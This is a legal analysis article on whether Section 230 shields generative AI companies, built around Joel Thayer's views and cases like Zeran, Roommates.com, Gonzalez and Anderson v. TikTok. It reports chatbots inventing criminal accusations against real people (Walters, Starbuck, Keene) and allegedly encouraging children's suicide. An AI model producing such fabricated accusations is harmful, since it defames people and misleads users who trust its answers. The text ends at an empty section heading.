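# Joel Thayer on Section 230 and generative AI

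## What Section 230 protects and who Joel Thayer is

Congress enacted Section 230 in 1996, as part of the Communications Decency Act, to limit the liability of online services for content that other people provide. A person defamed in a Facebook post, for example, can usually sue whoever wrote it but not Facebook. Section 230 is harder to apply to generative AI, which is software that composes text, images or other media in response to a prompt, because its output may not have existed anywhere before. Lawyers disagree about whether that output is still someone else's content or the company's own. Joel Thayer, a technology lawyer who addresses this question, is a critic of the courts' broad reading of Section 230.

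Mark Walters's lawsuit against OpenAI is about the simplest example of the problem. The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to summarise the complaint in a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. Tedone (2026), in *One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, recounts that after several failed attempts, ChatGPT returned a fictitious answer in which Walters, a radio host, had been involved in embezzlement. Walters was not a party to the lawsuit, and the complaint did not mention him. He sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

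Suppose a company in OpenAI's position is sued over an accusation in its AI system's output and pleads Section 230. If the accusation is third-party content (information provided by someone other than the service), the suit probably ends there, however false or hurtful the accusation was. If it is first-party speech (the service's own expression), Section 230 does not apply and the court turns to ordinary defamation law. The Congressional Research Service likewise notes in *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* that if the protection extends to a system's output, people defamed by that output may have no claim against the company behind it.

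### The problem Congress addressed

American defamation law has long distinguished publishers from distributors. A newspaper that prints a defamatory statement is liable for it much as the writer is, while a bookstore or library is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, what was in the book. Online services in the early 1990s were hard to classify because they carried far more text than any newspaper but read very little of it.

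In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, a New York trial court in 1995 treated the online service Prodigy as a publisher. An unknown user of Prodigy's financial bulletin board, "Money Talk", had accused the securities firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud and other crimes, and the firm sued Prodigy. The firm relied largely on how Prodigy had advertised itself. According to the text of the decision on Issues in Internet Law, one of Prodigy's directors had written newspaper articles presenting it as a family-oriented network with editorial control over what its members posted. Prodigy also used software to screen messages for offensive language and retained "Board Leaders" to enforce its content guidelines. These efforts fell far short of covering every message, but the court held that by attempting such control Prodigy had exposed itself to liability as a publisher, according to the case digest at Internet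 Library. By contrast, the judge compared services with no editorial power over their material to a library or bookstore, according to *Judge clears way for libel suit in cyberspace*, a news item from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

This created a perverse incentive. A service that removed some bad posts became legally responsible for all the ones it missed, so it was safer to remove nothing. Congress responded the following year with Section 230. One of the law's stated policies is "to remove disincentives" for building and using filtering tools, and the heading of its operative subsection refers to protection for "Good Samaritan" blocking and screening.

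### The statute, phrase by phrase

Most of the litigation depends on subsection (c)(1), a 26-word sentence in the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, which also contains the definitions. The sentence has three operative parts.

- "No provider or user of an interactive computer service" identifies who gets the protection. An interactive computer service is, roughly, anything that gives multiple users access to a computer server. Courts have had no trouble fitting Google and Meta into it, according to a brief overview, the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230*. The definition also takes in providers of software tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", or that search, organize or translate it.
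- "Shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" identifies what the protection is against. It does not cover every lawsuit that an online service might face, only those that would hold the service responsible in the role of publisher or speaker.
- "Any information provided by another information content provider" identifies the material. The important word is "another". A service gets no help from this sentence with information that it provided itself.

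Protection then depends on who counts as an information content provider. Subsection (f)(3) defines the term as any person or entity "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online. The words "in part" mean that a single piece of content can have more than one provider. If a user writes a post and the service does enough to it to become a second provider, the service loses its protection for that post. Congress did not define "development", and much of the later case law concerns how much a service has to do before it has developed something.

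Courts have turned the sentence into a three-part test, which usually goes by the name of a Ninth Circuit case, *Barnes v. Yahoo*. As Dynamis LLP's *Section 230 Under Fire* lays it out, Section 230 bars a claim when:

1. the defendant provides an interactive computer service;
2. the claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker; and
3. someone else provided the content at issue.

The defendant needs all three. *Barnes* illustrates the second. Cecilia Barnes claimed that Yahoo had negligently failed to remove fake profiles of her, and Section 230 defeated that claim. But she also alleged that a Yahoo employee had promised to take the profiles down, and the court let her pursue that claim because a duty to keep a promise comes from the promise, not from being a publisher.

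A chatbot company sued for defamation could probably satisfy the first two parts fairly easily. It gives many users access to its servers, and defamation is the standard example of a claim that treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker. The dispute over AI output is almost entirely about the third part.

Subsection (c)(2), which people often confuse with (c)(1), protects services that take material down. A service is not liable for voluntarily restricting access, in good faith, to material it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", or for giving others the technical means to do the same. Unlike (c)(1), this protection requires good faith when the service itself removes material, and it applies whether or not someone else provided the material. It might help an AI company whose filter refuses a request, but it is hard to see how it would help one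 whose system produces a false accusation.

Congress also exempted federal criminal law, intellectual property law and communications privacy law from Section 230, and since 2018 the section has not blocked certain claims over sex trafficking. Defamation is not exempt. It is a matter of state law, and subsection (e)(3) forbids liability under any state law that is inconsistent with Section 230, so the federal statute can end a suit like Walters's even when every element of the state-law claim is present.

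### How Zeran made the protection broad

The text can be read narrowly, to mean that Congress only reversed *Stratton Oakmont* and treated online services like bookstores instead of publishers. A service would then still be liable if it knew about a libel and left it up. The Fourth Circuit rejected that reading in 1997, in the first major appellate decision on the statute.

In April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, somebody posted a notice on an America Online (AOL) bulletin board advertising T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack. It told buyers to call "Ken" at the Seattle home number of Kenneth Zeran, the plaintiff, who had nothing to do with it. Zeran ran his business from that number and could not change it. He called AOL the same day, and an employee assured him that the post would come down but said AOL did not print retractions. More posts followed. By the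 end of the month he was receiving an abusive call roughly every two minutes, some of them death threats.

Zeran argued that once AOL knew of the hoax, it had a duty to remove the posts promptly, tell its subscribers they were false and screen for new ones. In *Zeran v. America Online, Inc*, Chief Judge Wilkinson (1997) held that Section 230 barred the whole claim. He read the statute as ruling out any suit that blames a service for performing a publisher's "traditional editorial functions", which include choosing what to run, editing it, delaying it and taking it down. The court treated distributor liability as a kind of publisher liability, so AOL kept its protection even after it was told about the posts.

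Wilkinson defended the result as Congress's choice. He reasoned that whoever posted the messages remained accountable, and that Congress had only ruled out lawsuits against intermediaries as a way to deter harmful speech. This did little to help Zeran, since nobody had identified the poster. But Wilkinson's reasoning matters for later cases because he assumed that every protected item has another speaker whom the law could in principle reach.

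The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in June 1998, and many other federal courts adopted its interpretation, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Zeran v. America Online, Inc. (4th Cir.)*. An early critique in the *Journal of Internet Law*, *Zeran v. AOL* (1998), subtitled "Why the Fourth Circuit is Wrong", argued that the court was wrong to exempt services from distributor liability as well as publisher liability. Critics of broad readings of Section 230 still tend to begin with this case.

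### How Roommates.com limited it

*Zeran* settled that a service keeps its protection when it merely carries, or fails to remove, what a user wrote, but left open what happens when the service contributes to the content. The Ninth Circuit gave the leading answer in 2008, in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*.

Roommates.com matched people who had a spare room with people who wanted one. To register, users had to use drop-down menus to give their sex, their sexual orientation, whether they had children, and what they would accept in a roommate. They could then write whatever they liked in an open box at the end. Fair housing groups sued, arguing that the site was helping people discriminate in ways that housing law forbids.

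Suppose a Roommates.com user does not want to live with children. If she states that preference through the menu, the site has written the question and the possible answers and required her to pick one before she can use the service. If the preference is unlawful, the site helped make it so, and the court held that this made Roommates.com a developer of the content and therefore one of its providers. If she instead types "no kids" into the open box, the site publishes the same preference to the same readers, but it did not ask for it or suggest the words. She is then the only provider, and Section 230 protects the site. The summary in WILMap, Stanford's database of laws on intermediary liability, also describes sites as immune for free-form text but not for menus with limited choices.

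This test is called material contribution. A service can edit a user's post for length or spelling, or put it in a standard layout, and keep its protection, because those changes don't make the post illegal. It loses the protection when it contributes materially to the illegality. So a court has to identify the specific content the plaintiff complains of, here a discriminatory preference, and work out who put it there. In a case like Walters's, that content would be the accusation of embezzlement. The AI dispute depends on whether the company, the user who typed the prompt or the writers of the training text put it there.

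### Losing the protection is not losing the case

Section 230 is a defence, and a company without it is liable only if the plaintiff proves a claim. Both sides of the public argument sometimes talk as though such a company were automatically liable.

Roommates.com, for example, lost its argument for immunity over its menus but still won the lawsuit. Goldman (2008), in *Roommates.com Denied 230 Immunity by Ninth Circuit En Banc*, reported that the judges split 8 to 3 and sent the case back to the trial court, which still had to decide whether the site had violated the Fair Housing Act. Four years later, the Ninth Circuit decided that it had not, because the Act does not cover a person's choice of whom to share a home with.

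Walters also lost when Judge Tracie Cason granted summary judgment to OpenAI on 19 May 2025, as Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* reported. She decided the case under defamation law, which generally requires a plaintiff to show a false statement of fact and some degree of fault. A public figure has to show "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. That standard is hard to apply to software. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* suggests that courts may look instead at the company's conduct, such as whether it was reckless in training or deploying the model, or failed to correct an error after notice.

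Two suits against Google are now testing this, though neither plaintiff has proved his claim. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck proceed with a suit alleging that a chatbot falsely accused him of sexual assault. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reported that the judge decided this stage on ordinary defamation precedents but acknowledged that the case might eventually raise novel questions about AI. In Illinois, James Keene alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he counts as a limited public figure and will have to prove actual malice. He hopes to do so by showing that the false statements continued despite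 his repeated complaints.

### Joel Thayer

Thayer is president of the Digital Progress Institute, a non-profit that works on technology and telecommunications policy and describes its aim as bipartisan, incremental progress. Nicholas Degani, a former senior counsel at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), co-founded it in 2021. Thayer is also a senior fellow for AI and emerging technology at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that veterans of the first Trump administration set up, and a senior fellow at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, according to the biography on ProMarket's *Joel Thayer* page. Earlier he clerked for FCC Chairman Ajit Pai and Federal Trade Commission (FTC) member Maureen Ohlhausen, worked for two members of Congress, and was policy counsel at ACT | The App Association, a trade group for app developers. He has practised law at Phillips Lytle and founded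 his own firm, Thayer PLLC. In April 2025 he turned down a job as chief of staff to FTC Commissioner Mark Meador to stay at the Digital Progress Institute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Thayer Passes on FTC Post to Continue DPI's Policy Push* (2025) reported. Much of his work concerns the power of large technology companies. He has testified in Congress on privacy and on protecting children online, and he and Asad Ramzanali have argued that Google built its lead in AI on an illegal monopoly in search. His earlier views on Section 230 concern recommendation algorithms, which select and order existing content for each user and were at issue in the Supreme Court case *Gonzalez v. Google*.

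## Thayer's case against protecting recommendation algorithms

Thayer's main complaint is that social media companies claim two incompatible legal statuses. They invoke Section 230 when someone sues over a harmful post, arguing that a user wrote it, but invoke the First Amendment when a state tries to regulate which posts they promote or remove, arguing that choosing posts is their own speech. He made this argument in a 2024 Newsweek article. By then, the Supreme Court had considered whether Section 230 covers recommendations and declined to decide.

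### Gonzalez v. Google

Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student, died in the Islamic State (ISIS) attacks on Paris in November 2015. Her family and those of other victims sued Google, which owns YouTube. They alleged that Google had aided and abetted terrorist attacks by letting ISIS post videos and by recommending those videos to users, according to *Gonzalez v. Google LLC*, a case summary from the Knight Institute, a free speech centre at Columbia University. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 protected Google.

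The families argued that Google itself is acting when YouTube's software picks a video and shows it to someone who did not ask for it. Nobody claimed that Google had made the videos. The federal government agreed that recommendations fall outside the statute. According to a later court brief by TechFreedom (2026), a think tank that defends Section 230, government lawyers proposed that the law protects hosting a video but not designing and running an algorithm that targets it at particular users.

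Google replied that nobody can draw that line, because every site has to arrange its content somehow. Some show an almost unfiltered feed, others hand-pick items for the homepage, and YouTube predicts what each viewer will find relevant. Google argued that the government had no principle for protecting some of these methods and not others. At oral argument, Justice Kagan made much the same point, that "you can't present this content without making choices", while Justice Gorsuch remarked in passing that text an AI composes might be different.

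Search is a hard case for anyone who wants to separate sorting from publishing. A search engine picks a few links out of millions of pages and ranks them, and it would be useless without that ranking. If the ranking made each result Google's own speech, Google could be liable for defamatory pages that it only listed. Search differs from YouTube's recommendations in that the user asks for something, but this looks like a difference of degree, because the recommendations also respond to what the viewer has done.

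Google's argument works well against a rule that strips protection from anything that involves an algorithm, but it's less convincing as a reason to protect every design decision a platform makes. The Knight Institute has proposed a middle position, close to the test from *Roommates.com*, under which recommendations keep their protection unless the platform materially contributes to the illegality in some way beyond amplifying the speech.

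The Supreme Court adopted none of these positions. In May 2023, on the same day it decided *Gonzalez*, it ruled in *Twitter v. Taamneh* that a very similar complaint failed under the Anti-Terrorism Act itself. The Gonzalez family's lawyers had conceded that their allegations were materially identical, as Inside Class Actions' *The U.S. Supreme Court Punts on Section 230 in Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) explains. In a three-page unsigned opinion, the justices set aside the Ninth Circuit's judgment and sent the case back without addressing Section 230. TechFreedom infers that they avoided the issue partly because they could not find a workable line. The questions at oral argument make that plausible, but the opinion relies only on the weakness of the underlying claim.

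Thayer discussed the case at a Federalist Society forum four weeks before the argument. The Free State Foundation's *Panel Discusses Gonzalez v. Google and the Future of Section 230 Immunity* (2023) dates the webinar to 24 January 2023, while the Federalist Society lists the recording under 31 January. In their notices, the two organisations list him as a panellist with Ashkhen Kazaryan and Randolph May but do not report what he argued, so his documented position comes from his writing.

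### The neutrality proposal

In the Newsweek article, Thayer distinguishes publishers, which people can sue over the content they curate, from passive platforms, which the law protects. He observes that Meta and X describe themselves in their terms of service as places where users communicate, and he thinks that to that extent they resemble an internet provider such as Verizon. But Verizon does not claim a right to remove customers for their politics, and Thayer accuses the social media companies of doing so. His examples include Twitter's treatment of the *New York Post* before an election and Meta's silencing of people who dissented on COVID-19.

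Thayer wrote in 2024, while the companies were challenging a Texas social media law in *NetChoice v. Paxton*, arguing that it forced them to carry speech against their will. He considered this opportunistic, since the same companies disclaim responsibility for users' posts when Section 230 is at issue. He warned that the two protections together would let them hide news, defame people and "even change history with their AI tools" with impunity, and gave Google's Gemini as an example. Although he already had generative AI in mind, he did not argue there that AI output is the company's own content and therefore outside Section 230. If anything, he seems to have assumed that the companies' existing protections might cover it.

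Thayer proposes that if the Supreme Court exempted the companies from non-discrimination laws, Congress should tie their Section 230 immunity to non-discrimination rules. Companies could seek immunity only when they "curate on a neutral basis". A company that curated by race, religion or political position would lose the immunity, and users could sue it like any other publisher.

The present statute has no such requirement. Subsection (c)(1) forbids treating a service as the publisher of other people's information, a rule that would be strange if it covered only services that never act like publishers. Subsection (c)(2) protects a service that removes material it "considers" objectionable, which is a judgement about content. Congress also wrote Section 230 partly to reverse the result in *Stratton Oakmont*, which Prodigy lost because it was not passive.

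None of this refutes Thayer's proposal, because he offers it as a reform for Congress to enact, not as a reading of the existing text. But he also describes Section 230 immunity as the kind "reserved for a mere platform", which is a claim about current law. That claim is much closer to the rule Congress rejected in 1996 than to the one it enacted.

Thayer's proposal would miss much of what people dislike about recommendation algorithms. A feed that ranks videos by how long people are likely to watch them does not select by race, religion or politics, so it could probably keep its immunity under his rule even while it recommended dangerous material to children. A Catholic discussion forum that removed attacks on the faith might lose its immunity. Thayer calls the idea "light-touch", but a court would have to decide whether each disputed removal was political, and he does not specify whether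 a company that failed the test would lose protection for one post or for all of them.

### Anderson v. TikTok

The Supreme Court decided the Texas case together with a similar one from Florida in July 2024, as *Moody v. NetChoice*. According to Calvert's *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230* (2026), the Court ruled that the First Amendment protects platforms' editorial judgements about which third-party speech to display and how. This was close to the outcome Thayer had feared. Eight weeks later, the Third Circuit used the same ruling against TikTok.

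Nylah Anderson was ten. According to her mother's complaint, TikTok's algorithm put a "Blackout Challenge" video on her For You Page, the feed of videos that TikTok selects for each user. The challenge encouraged people to film themselves choking until they passed out. Nylah tried it and died. Her mother, Tawainna Anderson, sued for negligence and product liability, and the trial court dismissed the case under Section 230. Shwartz (2024), in *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc*, writing for the majority, revived it. Her reasoning has four steps:

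1. Section 230 protects a service from suits over information that someone else provided, but not from suits over its own speech.
2. Under *Moody*, a feed that reflects a platform's editorial judgements is the platform's own expressive product.
3. If curating the feed is first-party speech under the First Amendment, it is first-party speech under Section 230 too.
4. Anderson is suing over TikTok's recommendation of the video, so Section 230 does not bar the claim.

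The third step is the doubtful one. The First Amendment question is whether the government is interfering with someone's expression, whereas Section 230 depends on who provided the information at issue. A newspaper expresses something by choosing which readers' letters to print, but the readers still wrote the letters. The majority answers that the information at issue was the recommendation, not the video. Yet a recommendation conveys little more than "you may like this", and it would have conveyed the same thing about a cooking video. This one was dangerous because of the video's content, which a user supplied. Still, that user did not choose to send the video to a ten-year-old. TikTok's software allegedly sent it, and it is hard to attribute that choice to anyone but TikTok.

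The majority limited its holding. *Moody* had left aside algorithms that respond solely to how users behave online, and TikTok conceded that the complaint did not describe such an algorithm. The judges also did not decide what would happen if a child found the video through TikTok's search box, because TikTok might then be more like a repository than a promoter. They left the trial court to decide whether Section 230 bars any claims that do not depend on the algorithm.

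Judge Paul Matey agreed in a separate opinion that much of the suit should go ahead, but he did not rely on *Moody*. He began with telegraph companies, which were ordinarily not responsible for the messages they carried but could be liable if they knew a message was harmful. Courts in the 1990s drew a similar line between publishers and distributors for online services. Matey concluded that Congress used "publisher" to refer only to the stricter kind of liability, and that *Zeran* was wrong to include distributors. On this reading, TikTok is immune for merely hosting the videos, but not for continuing to distribute them after it allegedly knew that children were dying, or for recommending them, which he considered TikTok's own conduct.

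Neither opinion depends on neutrality. TikTok could have treated every religion and political party alike and still lost under both.

In December 2025, Thayer quoted Matey while testifying to a House subcommittee in favour of several child safety bills. Matey had written that TikTok's reading of Section 230 "smuggles constitutional conceptions" of free trade in ideas into a world without accountability. Thayer changed the subject of that sentence to "Big Tech" and used it to answer the objection that the bills would stifle speech. He also said that chatbots had already caused some children's deaths by encouraging suicide, but he did not discuss whose speech a chatbot's words are. *Testimony of Joel Thayer* (Thayer, 2025) never mentions Section 230. It shows that he shares Matey's view of the industry, but it is not good evidence that he accepts Matey's theory of distributor liability, and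 it is even weaker evidence that he accepts the majority's theory of first-party speech.

### Objections to the ruling

Eric Goldman, a law professor who defends Section 230, was scathing about both opinions in *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit*. His main objection is that the majority's reasoning has no limit. Every service curates, and even showing the newest posts first is an editorial choice, so if any expressive curation turns users' posts into first-party speech, Section 230 protects almost nothing. Techdirt's *The Third Circuit's Section 230 Decision In Anderson v. TikTok* similarly argues that the decision to host a post is also protected expression, so hosting would lose its immunity by the same logic.

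Goldman thinks the majority's caveat about search does not solve this problem, because search results also come from expressive algorithms. The court suggested that search results might differ because they respond to "specific user input", but a For You Page responds to what the user has watched, and it is unclear whether following an account would count as such input. He also notes that *Moody* never mentions Section 230. These objections are hard to answer, and they don't depend on whether TikTok behaved well.

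Goldman argues against Matey that subsection (c)(1) mentions a "speaker" as well as a "publisher", and that a reading based on "publisher" gives "speaker" no effect. He adds that a congressional committee endorsed *Zeran* in 2002. That is fairly weak evidence of what Congress meant six years earlier, though it shows that legislators knew how courts were reading the law.

Huddleston (2026), in *Anderson, Algorithms, and Section 230 After NetChoice*, focuses more on the consequences, arguing that litigation costs could significantly harm innovation and expression, particularly on smaller platforms. This is a good reason to want early dismissals, but it doesn't determine what the statute means, and a parent in Anderson's position would say that immunity does harm too. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, thought the court had reached the right result by doubtful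 reasoning. That position is coherent, since one can want TikTok held responsible for its design without believing that recommending someone else's video makes it TikTok's speech.

### Courts since Anderson

According to TechFreedom, *Anderson* is still the exception among federal appeals courts. The Fourth Circuit held in *M.P. v. Meta* in 2025 that a platform does not lose its immunity by prioritising engagement, and the Supreme Court declined to hear that case in October. In the Ninth Circuit's *Doe v. Meta*, two women partly blame Facebook's algorithms for the loss of their villages in the genocide of Rohingya Muslims in Myanmar. They asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*.

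Individual judges have been more receptive. In April 2026, two members of the *Doe* panel, Marsha Berzon and Ryan Nelson, wrote concurrences that would limit Section 230's protection to activities like traditional publishing, which Calvert considers a poor fit for a statute about fast-changing technology. In July, Judge James Ho dissented from a ruling that blocked a Texas law on monitoring and filtering. Calvert (2026) warns in *A Win for Social Media Platforms in Texas* that Ho's approach would also undermine Section 230's protection. These opinions are not binding, but they give the Supreme Court more reason to take up the question it avoided in *Gonzalez*.

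New York's highest court had a chance to address it in *Patterson v. Meta*. Survivors and relatives of victims of the racist mass shooting at a Buffalo supermarket in 2022 sued several social media companies, alleging that addictive design and extreme content had helped radicalise the gunman. A mid-level appeals court dismissed the suits 3–2 in July 2025. Goldman reported in *Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Mass-Shooting* that the court relied on both Section 230 and the First Amendment, the combination Thayer objects to.

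The Court of Appeals upheld the dismissal by 4 to 3 on 23 November 2026, but mostly for a different reason (Peltz, 2026, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*). Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, explains that the claims against Meta, Google and Reddit failed on causation because the gunman's decision to commit murder broke the link between their design choices and the deaths. The court relied on Section 230 only for the claims against Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan, because the plaintiffs had not specified what was addictive about those services. Judge Caitlin Halligan, who supplied the fourth vote, thought that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged addictive design by the larger platforms. She also doubted that the court's earlier endorsement of the "traditional editorial functions" test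 settles whether modern platforms' activities are such functions. The majority limited its causation ruling to cases in which the design harmed the gunman and not the plaintiffs directly, so a child who sues over her own addiction could still raise the Section 230 question in New York.

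## Whether a chatbot's answer is the company's own content

Thayer does not appear to have applied Section 230 to generative AI in his published articles, congressional testimony or policy papers, so the argument that AI output falls outside Section 230 comes from others. His closest work is *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (Thayer, 2026), which argues that chatbots have a weaker claim to free speech protection than social media does, because they respond to individual users' prompts and so may work more like tools than speakers. He rejects the comparison with a library or bookstore and likens a chatbot to an "interactive search engine".

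That comparison would not help a critic of Section 230, since courts have generally protected search engines. There is also some tension between denying that a chatbot's answer is the company's expression when a state regulates it and calling it the company's content when a victim sues. This would be close to the reverse of the double standard that Thayer accuses the platforms of. A critic could probably reconcile the two claims, because a company whose faulty software prints a false criminal record has produced that record whether or not it meant to express anything. But Thayer has made only the First Amendment claim, that the answer is not the company's expression.

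His other recent articles also leave the question open. Thayer (2026), in *If Congress Wants One National Standard for Online Child Safety*, says that a federal law broad enough to displace most state regulation of AI should include a right to sue chatbot companies, but does not discuss whether Section 230 would obstruct those suits. Thayer (2025), in *To Fight Fake News, We Must Rein in AI*, complains that AI companies use other people's writing without permission, which is a copyright dispute that Section 230 does not affect.

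### The argument, premise by premise

The people who do make the argument reason roughly as follows:

1. Section 230 protects a company only from liability for information that someone else provided.
2. A generative AI model composes its output.
3. The company that builds and runs the model is at least partly responsible for that output.
4. So Section 230 does not protect the company from suits over the output.

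Premise 1 restates the statute, and hardly anyone disputes it. Content can have more than one provider, so critics do not need to show that the company is the only author.

Premise 2 depends on how these systems work. During training, a company adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model is good at predicting the next fragment of text in a huge collection of writing. To answer a prompt, the model predicts one fragment, adds it to the text and predicts the next. It does not usually look up a stored passage, so ChatGPT could write a fluent accusation against Walters that was not in the complaint it was supposed to summarise.

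At the *Gonzalez* argument in February 2023, Justice Gorsuch said that AI now generates poetry and polemics, and that this goes beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting content. Those verbs come from the statute's description of the software tools it covers. His remark supports premise 2 but has no legal force. He offered it as an assumption while leading up to a question about recommendation algorithms.

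Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230 with Ron Wyden when both were in the House, agrees with the whole argument. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) quotes him as saying in 2023 that a provider must not have contributed to creating the content at issue, and that Section 230 "will not be a defense" when ChatGPT creates something unlawful. He took the same position that May in an interview with Marketplace, *Section 230 co-author says the law doesn’t protect AI chatbots* (2023). His view makes it harder to accuse the critics of misunderstanding the law's purpose, though a sponsor's opinion 27 years later is not authority on what the text means.

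Matt Perault, a technology policy scholar, focused on premise 3 in a 2023 Lawfare article, *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT*. He argued that ChatGPT co-creates its output and so meets the courts' material contribution test. He did not welcome that result, and warned that exposure to lawsuits would lead companies to restrict their products. A witness before the Senate Commerce Committee argued more bluntly from the statute's text that the company produces the output, so the output is not the information of "another". The witness still wanted Congress to say so in a new statute, fearing that lower courts would follow *Zeran* and extend the immunity beyond its text.

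Whether a company could have foreseen or prevented its chatbot's false statement matters a great deal to whether the company is at fault, but much less to who created the statement. One objection to premise 3 is that Google, for instance, cannot predict everything its Gemini chatbot will write, but this seems to confuse the two questions.

### Prompts, training data and search snippets

Jess Miers, now a law professor at the University of Akron, replied to Perault in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023). She argued that ChatGPT produces nothing until a user prompts it, which makes it like the open comment box on Roommates.com, a neutral tool that neither requires nor encourages unlawful content. She also argued that its output is entirely third-party information from the web, which the model rearranges much as a search engine does.

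Courts had already protected some text that software assembles. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, the Sixth Circuit held that Section 230 covers Google's search snippets, the few lines of text under each result. Colin O'Kroley had searched for his name and found a snippet that put the words "indecency with a child" just before the title of his unrelated lawsuit. The words came from the case listed before his in a legal bulletin, and Google's excerpt made the two cases look connected. Miers also cites *Obado v. Magedson*, in which a court protected the search terms that Google suggests as people type, because the suggestions show only that other users and websites have linked a person's name with those words.

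*O'Kroley* is probably the defenders' best precedent, because the damaging implication came from the way Google's software cut the text. But Google took every word in the snippet from the page, and a reader could click through and see the mistake. A model summarising the same bulletin could write a sentence stating that the two cases were the same, which nobody had claimed.

The comment box is a weaker comparison because Roommates.com published what its users typed there. Riehl asked for a summary and received an accusation that he had neither typed nor suggested.

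Eugene Volokh, another law professor, responds to the point about training data that all human speech rearranges words and patterns the speaker has met before, and that this does not excuse people who assemble them into defamatory statements, according to the Daily Journal's summary. If rearrangement were enough to make text third-party content, no author would count as the provider of their own work. According to a 2025 article in the journal of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, humans do remix too, but the analogy does not hold at the scale of the internet, and making AI companies answer for everything their models create could destroy the technology. That risk might be a good reason for Congress to protect the companies, but it does not show that somebody else wrote the output.

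Miers seems to have changed her position. In the comments under her Techdirt article, she wrote that the remixing argument "isn't the strongest" and that she preferred to treat the user's prompt as the point where content is created. By January 2026 she was telling Reason that chatbots express their developers' editorial framing, which makes the companies "at least partial 'creators'" and puts them outside Section 230. This is premise 3. She now favours a new immunity designed for generative AI and its mixed authorship. But she does not advocate simply excluding AI from the statute, and at a panel discussion reported by Andre Hiroki she warned that a blanket exclusion could also affect how services rank, sort and edit other people's posts.

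### Whether anyone is left to sue

It is doubtful that a chatbot can itself be the other information content provider, because the statute limits that role to a "person or entity". If it could, the company might keep its immunity even if the model composes the output, because the company would merely be carrying the chatbot's speech. That result would be strange, since nobody can collect damages from a chatbot.

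Volokh's 2023 paper *Large Libel Models?* raises this problem as an objection to immunity in general. He wrote that immunity would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone". Kenneth Zeran could at least look for the hoaxer. Walters could not blame Riehl for an accusation Riehl had not made, and if it originated with the model, no writer of the training text had made it either.

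Techdirt's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill* replies that people are still involved, and that the law can reach whoever prompts a system to produce a falsehood or knowingly spreads one. It adds that Riehl recognised the story about Walters as fake, so it is unclear who was harmed. The reply works for malicious users, but not when somebody asks an honest question and believes the answer. A search engine can give the same false answer to thousands of people without any of them republishing it. Whether Riehl believed the accusation is relevant to whether Walters had a good defamation claim, but not to who provided the content.

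Volokh's point is partly about consequences, and harsh consequences don't necessarily change what a statute means. But his point also bears on the text, because the defence requires that someone else provided the accusation, and it fails if nobody else plausibly did.

### Four kinds of output

The argument is much stronger for some AI output than for the rest, though both sides tend to treat it all alike. For example, a user might ask a chatbot about a local builder, who then sues over the answer.

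In the case of an invented accusation, the chatbot writes that the builder served time for fraud, though no source has ever connected him with any crime. This case best supports the critics, because the user did not supply the accusation and the training text supplied nothing beyond the words "builder" and "fraud". Defenders can say that the company never wanted a false answer, but this is again a point about fault.

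A former customer has written on her website that the builder steals deposits, and the chatbot quotes the page accurately, with a link. Premise 2 fails here because the customer provided the accusation. The builder can sue her for it. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, told Fortune (2025) that immunity often survives when AI is "extractive", pulling out quotes or snippets as a search engine does. If the chatbot adds that the customer's account is well documented, that statement is new content, and the company would need a separate defence for it.

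**A faulty summary.** Several pages mention the builder, and one says that a jury acquitted him of fraud. The chatbot condenses them into a paragraph that says he committed it. In *Roommates.com*, the Ninth Circuit said that a website would lose its immunity if it removed the word "not" from a user's message that someone "did not steal the artwork", because the edit would turn an innocent message into a libel. A summary that omits an acquittal does much the same thing. Defenders could answer that the court was imagining a deliberate edit, and that *O'Kroley* protected an accidental one. A court could reasonably go either way, though the chatbot's new sentence is harder to defend than a snippet. If a source had made the false claim and the chatbot had only paraphrased it, the company's position would be considerably better.

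**A falsehood that the user asked for.** Suppose a rival tells the chatbot to write a news story in which the builder steals deposits. Miers's argument about prompts is strongest here, because the rival provided the accusation. The builder could also sue the rival, particularly if the rival publishes the story. But the model may have added details of its own, such as a date, a sum of money and a victim. Goldman has suggested that the law might treat the model and the user as "some kind of co-creators", according to Reason. Under the material contribution test, the company's immunity would then depend on whether its share made the story unlawful. It probably would if the model invented evidence for the accusation, but probably not if it only polished the rival's grammar. Miers also argues, sensibly, that it's hard to justify liability as fair when a user has deliberately got around reasonable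 safeguards.

### Rulings in the United States

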